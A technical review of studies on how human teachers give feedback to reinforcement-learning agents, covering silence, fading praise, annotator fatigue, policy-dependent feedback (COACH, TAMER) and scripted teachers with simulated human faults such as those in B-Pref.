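The first set of instructions almost eliminated people's advantage. Scores fell to 447 and 371, almost the same as the script's 444 and 372. Tiredness probably wasn't the cause, because the other group judged the same videos at the same stage and scored 459 and 410. More likely, people who saved their praise for the best moves stopped marking the merely good ones, and the learner in this comparison apparently learned nothing from silence. If so, people lost their lead when the instructions made them judge more like the script.

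The researchers then kept the judgments fixed and changed how the agent interpreted silence. Counting silence as approval improved learning on both boards. This interpretation worked best even for the group told that silence would mean disapproval.

A simple check by the researchers weakens the inference that people are silent when they are satisfied. They invented one teacher who called every recorded move good and another who called every recorded move bad, and agents learned significantly better from the first. The recorded moves came from people trying to win, so they were much better than random ones, and any rule that favours them will help, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence.

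In another task, silence more often meant disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to teach a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. They sorted 227 training sessions by how often the teacher responded to correct and incorrect actions:

- In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones.
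- In 93, they usually responded to both.
- In 6, they usually punished incorrect actions and ignored correct ones.
- In 3, they seldom responded to either.

The researchers recruited partly from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Among paid online workers teaching the same dog, only 25 of 178 sessions (14%) followed the reward-focused pattern, and most people responded to both kinds of action. The share of teachers who use silence as criticism varies a lot with who is teaching.

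An agent can work out what a particular teacher's silence means. Suppose a teacher misjudges 5% of actions, stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are correct, and stays silent after 90% of those they think are wrong. Silence then follows a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and an incorrect one with probability 0.86. Silence from this teacher is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, while silence from a teacher with the opposite habits would be equally strong evidence that the action was right.

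Loftin and colleagues built a learner that estimates these habits during training from the actions already identified as right or wrong. In a study with human teachers, it learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. Many of these teachers had trained dogs, so the benefit would probably be smaller with teachers who give feedback on almost every action.

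In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, a scripted teacher mostly rewarded correct moves and ignored incorrect ones. A learner that knew this took 65 steps on average to identify the goal behaviour, one that had to infer it took 69, and one that ignored silence took 153. A learner that assumed the opposite habits failed in most runs because it took the silence after each mistake as approval. Griffith and colleagues' scripts skipped judgments at random, whether the action was right or wrong, so tests with them couldn't have exposed this kind of failure.

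## Why feedback changes and dwindles as training goes on

Loftin and colleagues' learner estimates how a teacher uses praise, criticism and silence, but it assumes that these habits stay the same throughout training. People often change them. Sophie's teachers gave more feedback over the first three quarters of their sessions, but other researchers have found that teachers give less as training continues. They may be tired or bored, satisfied with a learner that now succeeds, or resigned to one that doesn't. The learner should respond differently in each case. Silence means that the current behaviour is right if the teacher is satisfied, nearly the opposite if the teacher is frustrated, and little if the teacher is tired. Any feedback that a tired teacher still gives may also be less reliable.

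These explanations are hard to tell apart because the learner usually improves while the teacher tires. A study can separate them by comparing teachers of good learners with teachers of bad learners after equal time spent teaching, or by having people judge material that doesn't improve.

### A chat-room agent whose rewards fell as it learned

An early report of dwindling feedback comes from LambdaMOO, an online world where people chat and act by typing commands. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) put a program called Cobot in LambdaMOO's busiest room. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game, or staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it, and Cobot also counted hugs and spankings as weaker signals. It learned each user's preferences separately,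 partly because the researchers expected people to lose interest quickly if their training had no visible effect.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. User M alone gave 594 of the rewards and punishments.

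Cobot learned what its most committed teachers wanted, yet its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that a reinforcement learner was failing. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S liked comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Both users still gave less feedback as time went on. In *Cobot*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Isbell and colleagues conclude that users who get what they want see no need to keep giving rewards or to punish an occasional mistake.

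This reading is plausible, but two users are not much evidence for it. Isbell and colleagues don't report how often M and S were in the room, so the two users may have visited less. The researchers also point out that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and often grew tired of features they had liked at first. More punishment can't explain the decline, because the total amount of feedback fell as well as its average value. Satisfaction, boredom or absence could still explain it, and the experiment can't separate them.

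The Cobot result shows why average reward is a poor measure of success with human teachers. People may stop giving rewards because the learner has improved, which lowers the average. A falling average does mean worse behaviour when a scripted teacher passes on the task reward, because that teacher never stops.

### The same step, praised or scolded

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's judgment of an action depends on what the learner usually does. They had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them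 by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that third walk, which was identical in all three groups.

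| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on a bad dog's habits and to criticise it otherwise. Ratings in the bad group differed significantly from those in the alright and good groups (p < 0.01), but those two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part.

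Fatigue can't explain this result, because everyone had watched the same number of walks. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the learner's record from the effect of time spent teaching, which isn't possible with Cobot's logs. But it measured whether feedback was positive or negative, not how much people gave, and three short walks can't show how feedback changes over a long session. The descriptions may also have strengthened the effect by shaping what people expected from their dog.

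A scripted teacher that uses a fixed reward function or compares each action with a known good policy would rate this step the same in all three groups.

### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that changes in much the same way. The advantage function measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

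As before, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. It equals the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

Suppose the dog's first step commits it to one of three routes. The route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour is worth 6 and the shortest clean route is worth 10. The advantage of each route then depends on the dog's habits:

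| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of green route | Advantage of detour | Advantage of best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the green | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Crosses the green half the time, takes the detour otherwise | 4 | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| Always takes the detour | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Always takes the best route | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The detour earns praise while the dog performs badly and criticism once it performs well. Praise for the best route shrinks from 8 to 0 as the dog adopts it, so a teacher who gave feedback in this way would eventually stop, even without being tired. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this suits teachers well, because feedback goes to whatever most needs changing and nobody has to declare that training is over.

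The advantage explanation only partly fits their own data. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet people in the alright group rated that step at −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared it with what they wanted as well as with what the dog had been doing. The good group should have been the harshest, but its average rating was milder than the alright group's. That difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that people compute anything like an advantage.

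COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one component, the actor, chooses actions. A second, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected, and the actor adjusts its policy accordingly. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

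Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the agent from favouring an action merely because it takes that action often.

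If feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates raise the expected return until no small change to the policy would raise it further. The proof also holds if the teacher compares actions with some other standard, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state, so a teacher can criticize an unchanged detour without contradicting the theory. The theory does require the differences between a teacher's ratings to match the differences in return. The dog experiment can't test this because it compared ratings of only one step.

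TAMER, which acts on its predictions of the teacher's feedback, can choose the wrong action when praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using many quick rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for staying, it drove forward.

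This happens because TAMER treats each reward as the correct value for its prediction. Suppose the quick rewards had added up to a prediction of 8 for staying, and the prediction for driving forward was 4. A single reward of 1 for staying would then lower the prediction for staying, and once that fell below 4, the robot would choose to drive forward. With COACH, the same reward of 1 makes staying more likely. A script that gives the maximum reward for every correct action would never reveal this fault in TAMER.

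One of the paper's authors also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the algorithm credited feedback to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with less weight, to the ones before them. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several parts. These results are weak evidence about how COACH would work with ordinary users, because the only teacher knew the algorithm and deliberately reduced the praise over time.

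### Satisfied, tired or fed up

Most experiments let people stop when they like, so a short session can mean that the agent learned quickly or that the person got tired. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ended each session when the participant either believed the agent had learned or was tired of helping. Their 20 participants were university students with no machine learning experience. The researchers explained the best strategy for the mountain car task to everyone beforehand.

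Ten students judged the car's last action, which added 1 to its reward or took 1 away. The other ten told it to go left or right next, and it did. Both groups had half a second per step to respond, though they could adjust this. Students who recommended actions did so on more than twice as many steps as the others gave judgments (p = 0.037), and their input was almost twice as accurate. They also responded to almost twice the share of steps, but with a p-value of 0.11, this difference could easily be due to chance. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons. The accuracy result doesn't depend on this choice, since its p-value is about 0.00000000002.

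The judges' lower accuracy may come from delay rather than a poorer understanding of the task. The best action in the mountain car usually stays the same for many steps, so "go left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. A late judgment, however, is applied to a later action, which is often different because an untrained car changes its actions almost at random. Bignold and colleagues favour this explanation, and the pattern of errors supports it, since people who recommended actions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

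The students who recommended actions may have kept going because they preferred that kind of teaching, or because they could see the car following their advice. Most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent. The last advice before people quit often came when the car was high on the slopes, which it reached only after learning to rock back and forth. That fits satisfaction better than fatigue, but the researchers didn't record each person's reason for stopping. The two groups together averaged only about nine steps with advice per person, too few to show how teaching tires people.

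Bignold and colleagues do describe boredom in an earlier study by Cakmak and Thomaz, where some people who faced a stream of questions from a learner said they began to "turn their brain off". That learner decided when to ask, whereas most of the agents discussed here wait for the teacher to step in.

Frustration is easier to measure by asking people than by counting their feedback. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people aged 18 to 62 teach two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other took spoken directions, followed each one for several steps, and reused that direction whenever the agent came back to the same place. Half the participants started with each agent.

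People found the policy-shaping agent significantly more frustrating than the other agent (p = 0.0046), but they gave both about the same number of instructions and spent longer teaching the policy-shaping one. It needed more steps to finish the task, so they may have stayed because it still wasn't doing what they wanted. Frustration may drive people away over weeks of use, but in these sessions of a few minutes, people didn't give the more frustrating agent less feedback or quit earlier. Participants attributed their frustration to feeling powerless, not seeing how the agent used their input, complicated instructions and slow reactions, and none of them mentioned the agent's score.

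Krening and Feigh also ran tests with a scripted teacher that illustrate how a drop in human feedback can differ from random gaps. Two well-chosen directions, down and then right, were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps every time. But when the script gave advice at random on 20% of steps, and the agent followed each piece for five steps, the agent kept walking into walls and eventually did worse than one that followed each piece for a single step. Krening and Feigh argue that people who cut back keep the most important advice, and that anyone watching would have corrected the agent at the wall. They didn't test this comparison with people, but if they're right, a random script could lead researchers to reject a setting that works well with human teachers.

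A more direct way to separate satisfaction from fatigue is to make the learner worse and see whether feedback returns. Knox, Glass and colleagues tried this in *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), in one of two experiments on how often people give feedback. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the experiment made the agent behave worse whenever feedback slowed, which increased feedback but hurt the agent's performance. People too tired to respond would not have reacted this way, so at least part of the decline in feedback was a response to good behaviour. Boredom is harder to rule out, because mistakes could also prompt a bored teacher to respond.

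In the other experiment, Knox and colleagues varied whether people thought they were teaching an agent or criticising a fixed performance. This made little difference to their feedback. Apparently, people don't need to believe that the agent is learning from them to give feedback, at least for the length of an experiment.

### Simulating a teacher who leaves

If feedback will eventually stop, a learner needs a way to continue without it. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, studied this with a scripted teacher that they altered to give feedback late, skip some actions and stop early. The tasks were an eight-by-eight maze and a taxi game in which the agent had to pick up and deliver a passenger. The script gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to its target and −1 otherwise. It ignored walls when measuring distance, so it would also penalize a necessary detour.

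The researchers compared four learners over 30 runs each:

- A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, learned from the task reward alone.
- A second DQN added the teacher's feedback to the task reward.
- Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned from feedback alone.
- DQN-TAMER trained a network Q on the task reward and a separate network H on feedback, then chose the action with the highest combined score.

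DQN-TAMER's combined score is

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, and α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.37, so the teacher's influence fades and the agent ends up following the task reward.

In the delay test, feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. A learner that ignores delay therefore credits 70% of the signals to the wrong step. Some of these errors are harmless, because neighbouring steps are often both good or both bad. Even so, the learner that added feedback to the reward beat the plain DQN when feedback was immediate but did no better than it when feedback was late. Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER spread each signal over recent steps, and DQN-TAMER still learned well even though it used the wrong delay probabilities.

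When the script gave feedback on fewer actions, every learner that relied on it learned more slowly and reached lower rewards, and Deep TAMER was affected most. When the script stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it learned only from that feedback. DQN-TAMER kept improving by learning from the task reward and did best in both games.

That recovery depends on having a task reward, which many projects with human teachers lack. The scripted feedback also stopped on a schedule, regardless of what the agent had learned. Losing feedback does little damage if a person stops because the agent has succeeded, but more if they stop in frustration while it is still failing. Arakawa and colleagues simulated neither case, so their results show what happens when feedback ends but not when or why people would end it. They also trained a small robot car with a real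 person's facial expressions, and it learned its maze although the software misread about 15% of them. They present this as a demonstration and did not measure how the person's feedback changed.

### What annotators' records show about fatigue

People who label text for language models can provide cleaner evidence about fatigue. They often work through a fixed set of items, so if their labels get worse, the cause can't be that the learner has improved.

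*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of autopilot in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. It measured how many times in a row each person gave the same label. The average run rose from 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, steadily for two annotators and more weakly for the third. The two with the steady rise also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

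Fatigue would explain all of this, but so might a change in the texts. If the texts are split equally among three classes and come in random order, a careful annotator's runs of the same label average 1.5 texts. If 60% belong to one class and 20% to each of the others, the average rises to about 1.8 without any fatigue. An uneven mix can also lower the usual agreement score, which corrects for matches expected by chance. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three annotators and time was measured in batches rather than hours.

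*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels fell by 0.08 an hour when people simply chose the better response, by 0.06 with a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with the paper's own method, which also lets people record how unsure they are. Each method had only five annotators, and the researchers were testing a method they had invented. The direction of the change may be right, but the figures are not reliable enough to set the error rate of a scripted teacher.

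Fatigue is also hard to detect because people contradict themselves even when rested. A tired annotator who contradicts an earlier choice may be no less consistent than a rested one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Where they had found one response only slightly better the first time, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%).

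*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar instability in existing datasets by comparing each person's ratings of pairs of similar prompts. The typical annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In the PluriHarms dataset, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar rather than identical. Neither this analysis nor the three-day test relates inconsistency to time spent working, so they can't show whether fatigue adds to it.

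Other recent work addresses fatigue without measuring it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for changes in the annotator's state, and notes that most research on annotator bias concerns lasting differences between people. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assigns work according to mood and fatigue, but its annotators are simulated, and their fatigue rises whenever they pass a set number of labels. A learner that copes with this fatigue has been tested only against the researchers' assumption about how fatigue works.

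The annotation studies have no learner whose progress could affect the teacher, and the teaching experiments don't ask people to judge the same behaviour both early and late in a long session. An experiment could do both by mixing repeated clips into live training. One group would teach a learner that improves, while a second group would spend the same time judging one that never does. If both groups became less consistent in judging the repeated clips, that would point to fatigue. If only the group with the improving learner gave less feedback over time, that would point to satisfaction.

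## A robot-arm study of 22 teachers, and scripted teachers given human faults

The experiments on silence, delay and praise each used a different task and different people, so they can't show how these habits combine in one teacher. Huang and colleagues, who also surveyed robotics papers, measured five habits in the same group of people. They chose measures that could also serve as settings on a scripted teacher, so that researchers could make it slower, kinder or less reliable without running a new user study each time. Other researchers had already given scripted teachers human faults, but had mostly guessed what those faults should be.

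### Judging a robot arm

A robot arm held a plastic cup and had to lower it over a Sphero, a small ball-shaped robot that stayed still. At each step the arm could move forward, backward, left or right, or bring the cup down. The task reward was 100 for a catch and −100 for a failed attempt, minus 1 for every step. Huang and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on this reward until it caught the Sphero in 90% of 30 consecutive attempts. The scripted teacher treated this agent's choices as the correct actions.

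Twenty-four people from the campus took part, nearly all with little or no experience of robots. The researchers dropped two who hadn't followed the instructions. After 10 minutes of practice, each person spent 20 minutes judging ten trials, pressing one button for good and another for bad. The trials came from five recordings, so the arm learned nothing from the feedback. The study can therefore compare people's judgments with the script's, but it can't measure the score gap.

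Participants then watched the scripted teacher judge the arm and moved five sliders until it seemed to give feedback the way they had. This gave the researchers two descriptions of how each participant taught, one from the button presses and one from the participant's own view of their feedback.

### Five measures of a teacher

People could press more than once for the same move, so the researchers first reduced the presses to one verdict per move. They took the majority of presses between the start of the move and one second after its end, and counted a tie as no verdict. They defined the five measures as follows:

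- Frequency is the share of moves that received a verdict.
- Delay is the average time between a press and the start of the most recent move.
- Strictness is meant to capture how good a move has to be, compared with the alternatives, before the person praises it.
- Bias is 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of moves praised − share of moves that were the best available). Values above 0.5 indicate a lean towards praise.
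- Accuracy is the share of all moves that received a correct verdict, which means praise for the best move and criticism for any other.

Here is an invented log of ten moves:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Verdict | good | good | none | good | bad | good | good | none | good | bad |

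The teacher judged six of the ten moves correctly (1, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), so accuracy is 0.6. The teacher praised six moves, and five of the ten were the best available, so bias is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55.

Silence counts as a mistake in the accuracy score. This teacher was right about six of the eight moves they judged, or 75%, but couldn't have scored above 0.8 even by getting all eight right. Silence also lowers the bias score. A teacher who praised two of the five best moves and pressed nothing else would score 0.35, which indicates a critical teacher, even though they criticised nothing.

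The delay measurements have a similar problem. Moves came about 1.2 seconds apart, so a press 1.5 seconds after one move began was counted as a delay of 0.3 seconds after the next. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may not refer to the latest move, but believe most presses came before the next move began.

The strictness formula is harder to defend. It gives the best of the five possible moves a rank of 1, the worst a rank of 0, and the others 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Strictness is then

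½ × [average rank of praised moves + average of (1 − rank) over criticised moves].

The researchers expected a very strict teacher to score close to 1. But if the arm makes each of the five moves equally often, a teacher who praises only the best move scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81, and a teacher who criticises only the worst move gets the same score, from ½ × (0.625 + 1). Someone who presses at random scores about 0.5. In this case the formula measures how closely the feedback follows the script's ranking and doesn't distinguish a demanding teacher from a lenient one.

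### What the 22 people did

The paper reports that 51% of the 22 participants didn't judge every move, but 51% of 22 isn't a whole number, so the count was presumably 11 or 12. Everyone responded with some delay, as expected, since people have to see a move before they can judge it. Participants were also less accurate than the perfect script. They differed from one another more in frequency, delay and accuracy than in strictness and bias.

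Ninety percent of participants leaned slightly towards praise. This is better evidence of a bias than a count of positive rewards, because the measure accounts for how often the arm made the best move. Giving no feedback would have pushed the scores away from praise.

Most people's strictness scores fell between 50% and 70%, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people were more lenient than the perfect script. They suggest that people recognise several ways of doing a task and may want to be kind to the robot. These scores could equally come from people who ranked the moves differently or pressed the wrong button, given the problem with the formula. The bias result supports the conclusion better, because people who praise more moves than there are best moves must be praising some that the script would reject.

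People used sliders to estimate their own habits. For bias, their settings had a rank correlation of 0.634 (p = 0.002) with the values from their presses, so people who thought they praised more than others usually did praise more. The correlations for accuracy (0.332), delay (−0.154) and strictness (−0.011) were not significant. Eight people put their accuracy at 99% or higher, and seven put their delay at a hundredth of a second or less, far quicker than anyone can react.

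These three results don't all mean that people lack self-knowledge. With 22 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so the accuracy result is inconclusive. The strictness slider set how highly a move had to rank before the script praised it, while the formula measures something closer to agreement with the ranking, so the two might not have correlated even if everyone had known how strict they were. The researchers couldn't test frequency because the slider's minimum was one verdict per move. Thirteen people chose that minimum, and five said they might have gone lower.

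### One fault at a time

Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation to test how much each habit affects a learner. They used a taxi game like the one in the DQN-TAMER tests, and a learner that combines Q-learning with TAMER. A fully trained Q-learning agent served as the perfect scripted teacher. They changed one setting at a time and trained the learner five times for 2,000 episodes at each value.

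Learning was slower when feedback was less frequent, later or less accurate. Bias made little difference over the full training period, except when the script never gave negative feedback. It mattered more in the first 250 episodes, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the small game and long training let the learner recover. A learner taught by a person for 20 minutes wouldn't have time to do so.

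Leniency was the most harmful fault. As the script accepted lower-ranked moves, the learner got worse, and eventually it couldn't learn the task. This is probably because giving equal praise to the best move and a worse one doesn't teach the learner to prefer the best.

This need not contradict the Pac-Man study, where people who could approve any sensible move taught better than a script that accepted only one, because the alternatives those people approved also worked. The taxi script judged moves by rank, and the second-ranked move may start an equally short route or waste time. The simulation therefore shows that accepting worse moves is harmful, but it can't show whether real teachers' leniency is harmful. The researchers expect several faults together to do more harm than any one alone, but they didn't test combinations.

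### Consistency and quantity

Cruz and colleagues asked a related question, whether it is better for a teacher to give advice more often or to be right more often. Their simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way as it went. The robot earned 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for each ordinary step. A blunder, such as wiping the side where the cup stood, lost it 1 point and ended the attempt. The teacher was another trained agent that told the learner which action to take next.

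The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, from a quarter of the steps to all of them, and how often the advice was correct, which they call consistency. More frequent advice didn't help much, and it tended to reduce the reward slightly when only 75% of the advice was correct. Small changes in consistency mattered far more. With advice on a quarter of the steps, a learner whose teacher was right 80% of the time did about as well as one with no teacher, while advice that was right 95% of the time was about as good as perfect advice.

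Much of this is because a single mistake can ruin an attempt. Suppose the task takes 20 moves and the learner follows every piece of advice. If the teacher advises on five of the moves and is right 80% of the time, the chance that all five pieces are correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95%, the chance is 77%. If the teacher advises on all 20 moves, the chances drop to about 1% and 36%. Extra advice from an unreliable teacher mostly creates more opportunities for such a mistake. When the advice was poor, learners that ignored most of it did better than those that followed it.

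Cruz and colleagues and Huang and colleagues agree that wrong feedback harms learning, but they disagree about how often feedback is needed. This may be because they studied different types of feedback. Advice gives the learner the right move, so a little may be enough, while a verdict only marks the last move as right or wrong. The 80% and 95% levels are specific to this table-cleaning task, and a less reliable teacher might still help in a task where the learner can recover from a wrong move. The experiment shows how good a teacher has to be in this task, but it doesn't show how good people are, because no people took part.

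### The faulty teachers in B-Pref

For preference labels, the best-known set of faulty scripted teachers comes from Lee and colleagues, whose B-Pref benchmark also defined the perfect version. Their script starts with the task reward and can make five kinds of departure from it. Given two clips of H steps each, it first works out a weighted sum of reward for each clip:

G = Σ γ^(H−t) r(sₜ, aₜ), summing over t = 1 … H

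With γ at 1, every step counts equally. With γ below 1, earlier steps count for less, as if the teacher remembered mainly the end of the clip. The script then multiplies both sums by β and applies the Bradley-Terry formula, so it picks the clip with the larger sum more reliably when β is high. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

- The random teacher has β = 1, so it often picks the worse clip when the two are close.
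- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its labels.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer when both clips earn less than a threshold.
- The tying teacher calls the clips equal when the difference between them is less than a threshold.

The threshold is a tenth of the total reward the agent currently gets, on average, over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves.

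In an example with two three-step clips, clip A earns rewards of 6, 2 and 0, for a total of 8, and clip B earns 0, 2 and 5, for a total of 7. The perfect script picks A. The random teacher picks A with probability exp(8) / (exp(7) + exp(8)), or 0.73, and the mistaken teacher picks it with probability 0.9. The short-sighted teacher values A at 0.81 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 6.66 and B at 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 5 = 6.80, so it always picks B.

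The tying teacher's answer depends on the agent's progress. If the agent earns an average of 2 per step, the threshold is 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. This is less than the difference of 1, so the teacher picks A. Once the agent earns 4 per step, the threshold is 1.2 and the teacher calls the same pair a tie. The skipping teacher answers in both cases because each clip's reward is far above the threshold.

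Some of these settings have larger effects than their values suggest. In the benchmark's walking tasks, each clip lasts 50 steps, and with γ at 0.9 the last 10 steps carry about 65% of the weight. The effect of β depends on the scale of the task reward, so the same β can describe a careless teacher in one task and an almost perfect one in another. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the random teacher would pick A more than 99.99% of the time.

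### What each fault cost

Lee and colleagues tested two learners on four simulated tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a target. One learner, PrefPPO, was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, relabels all its past experience whenever the reward model changes, so it needs less new experience. Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and scored the agents by normalised return on the walking tasks and by success rate on the other two.

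They show the losses in graphs and give no numbers in the text. They report that both learners performed fairly well when the labels were correct, including those from the skipping and tying teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, which give wrong labels. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most of the tasks.

On the four-legged walking task, the teachers that skipped comparisons and those that called ties were more useful than the perfect script. The perfect script has to choose even when two clips are almost equal, so the reward model learns to separate behaviours that hardly differ. A person who says "about the same" avoids this. Calling a tie is therefore not really a fault, and a test that forces every teacher to choose may hide an advantage people have.

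*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) proposes a learner meant to withstand wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their score on particular datasets. That is the worst case among the methods the learner was meant to outperform, so a typical loss is probably much smaller.

The right error rate for a script is also uncertain. The same paper cites disagreement of about 25% between human labellers. If two people share the same aims and each makes independent mistakes at rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, so the 10% error rate in B-Pref gives 18% disagreement, and 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. If the two people want different things, some of their disagreement isn't error. One of the robotics papers that Huang and colleagues surveyed used a script with an error rate of 32.7% to represent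 a non-expert.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

The random and mistaken teachers make each error independently, so the errors largely cancel out with enough labels. People's differences from the scripted teacher can be concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them.

Two teachers with the same error rate can teach a robot different goals. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 clips of a robot trying to reach a marked area, and 100 of the clips end just outside it. A script that reverses 10% of its labels at random gets about 100 wrong, but only about 10 of those are near misses. The other 90 or so near misses are still labeled as failures, so the robot correctly learns that stopping just outside the area is usually a failure. A person who accepts every near miss also differs from the error-free script on 100 labels, but all of them are near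 misses, so the robot learns that stopping just outside the area is fine.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, found this kind of departure in practice. Their agents learn a range of skills, and the teacher sorts clips into useful categories or marks them as irrelevant. In one test, the categories were four target regions an agent could travel to. The researchers gave 400 labels themselves, in about 20 minutes, and disagreed with their scripted teacher on 30% of them. They attribute the disagreement partly to randomness, some of it built into the script, but mainly to paths that ended close to a region, which the script rejected and a person accepted.

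The skills learned from human and scripted labels still looked similar, so 30% disagreement did little visible harm here. But the labellers knew the method and the task, and the comparison was by eye. The human labellers' standard may also be better than the scripted one, if stopping close to the target is good enough.

Hussonnois and colleagues also tried faulty scripts on simulated walking robots. Reversing 10% of the labels did slight harm, while reversing more than half badly damaged the skills until the agents had further training on the task reward. Scripts that gave more weight to one end of a clip also did some harm, which the short clips of 25 steps may have limited. None of these scripts included leniency about near misses, the fault the researchers had found most important in their own labels.

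People's beliefs about an agent can also shift their labels systematically. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. For example, someone might prefer that a robot take a short route along a ledge if they trust its balance, but a longer route if they expect it to fall. A script that uses only the rewards in the two clips would give the same label in both cases.

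### Faults that change during training

A teacher's standards can also change while the agent learns. One participant in Huang and colleagues' study said they tolerated failed catches at first so that the robot could explore, then criticised more to make it catch faster. A fixed strictness setting can't represent such a change, and Huang and colleagues say their model covers differences between people but not changes within one person.

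B-Pref's tying and skipping thresholds change as the agent improves. As the tying threshold rises, the tying teacher overlooks larger differences in reward, whereas this participant became more demanding. The error rate and degree of short-sightedness stay constant.

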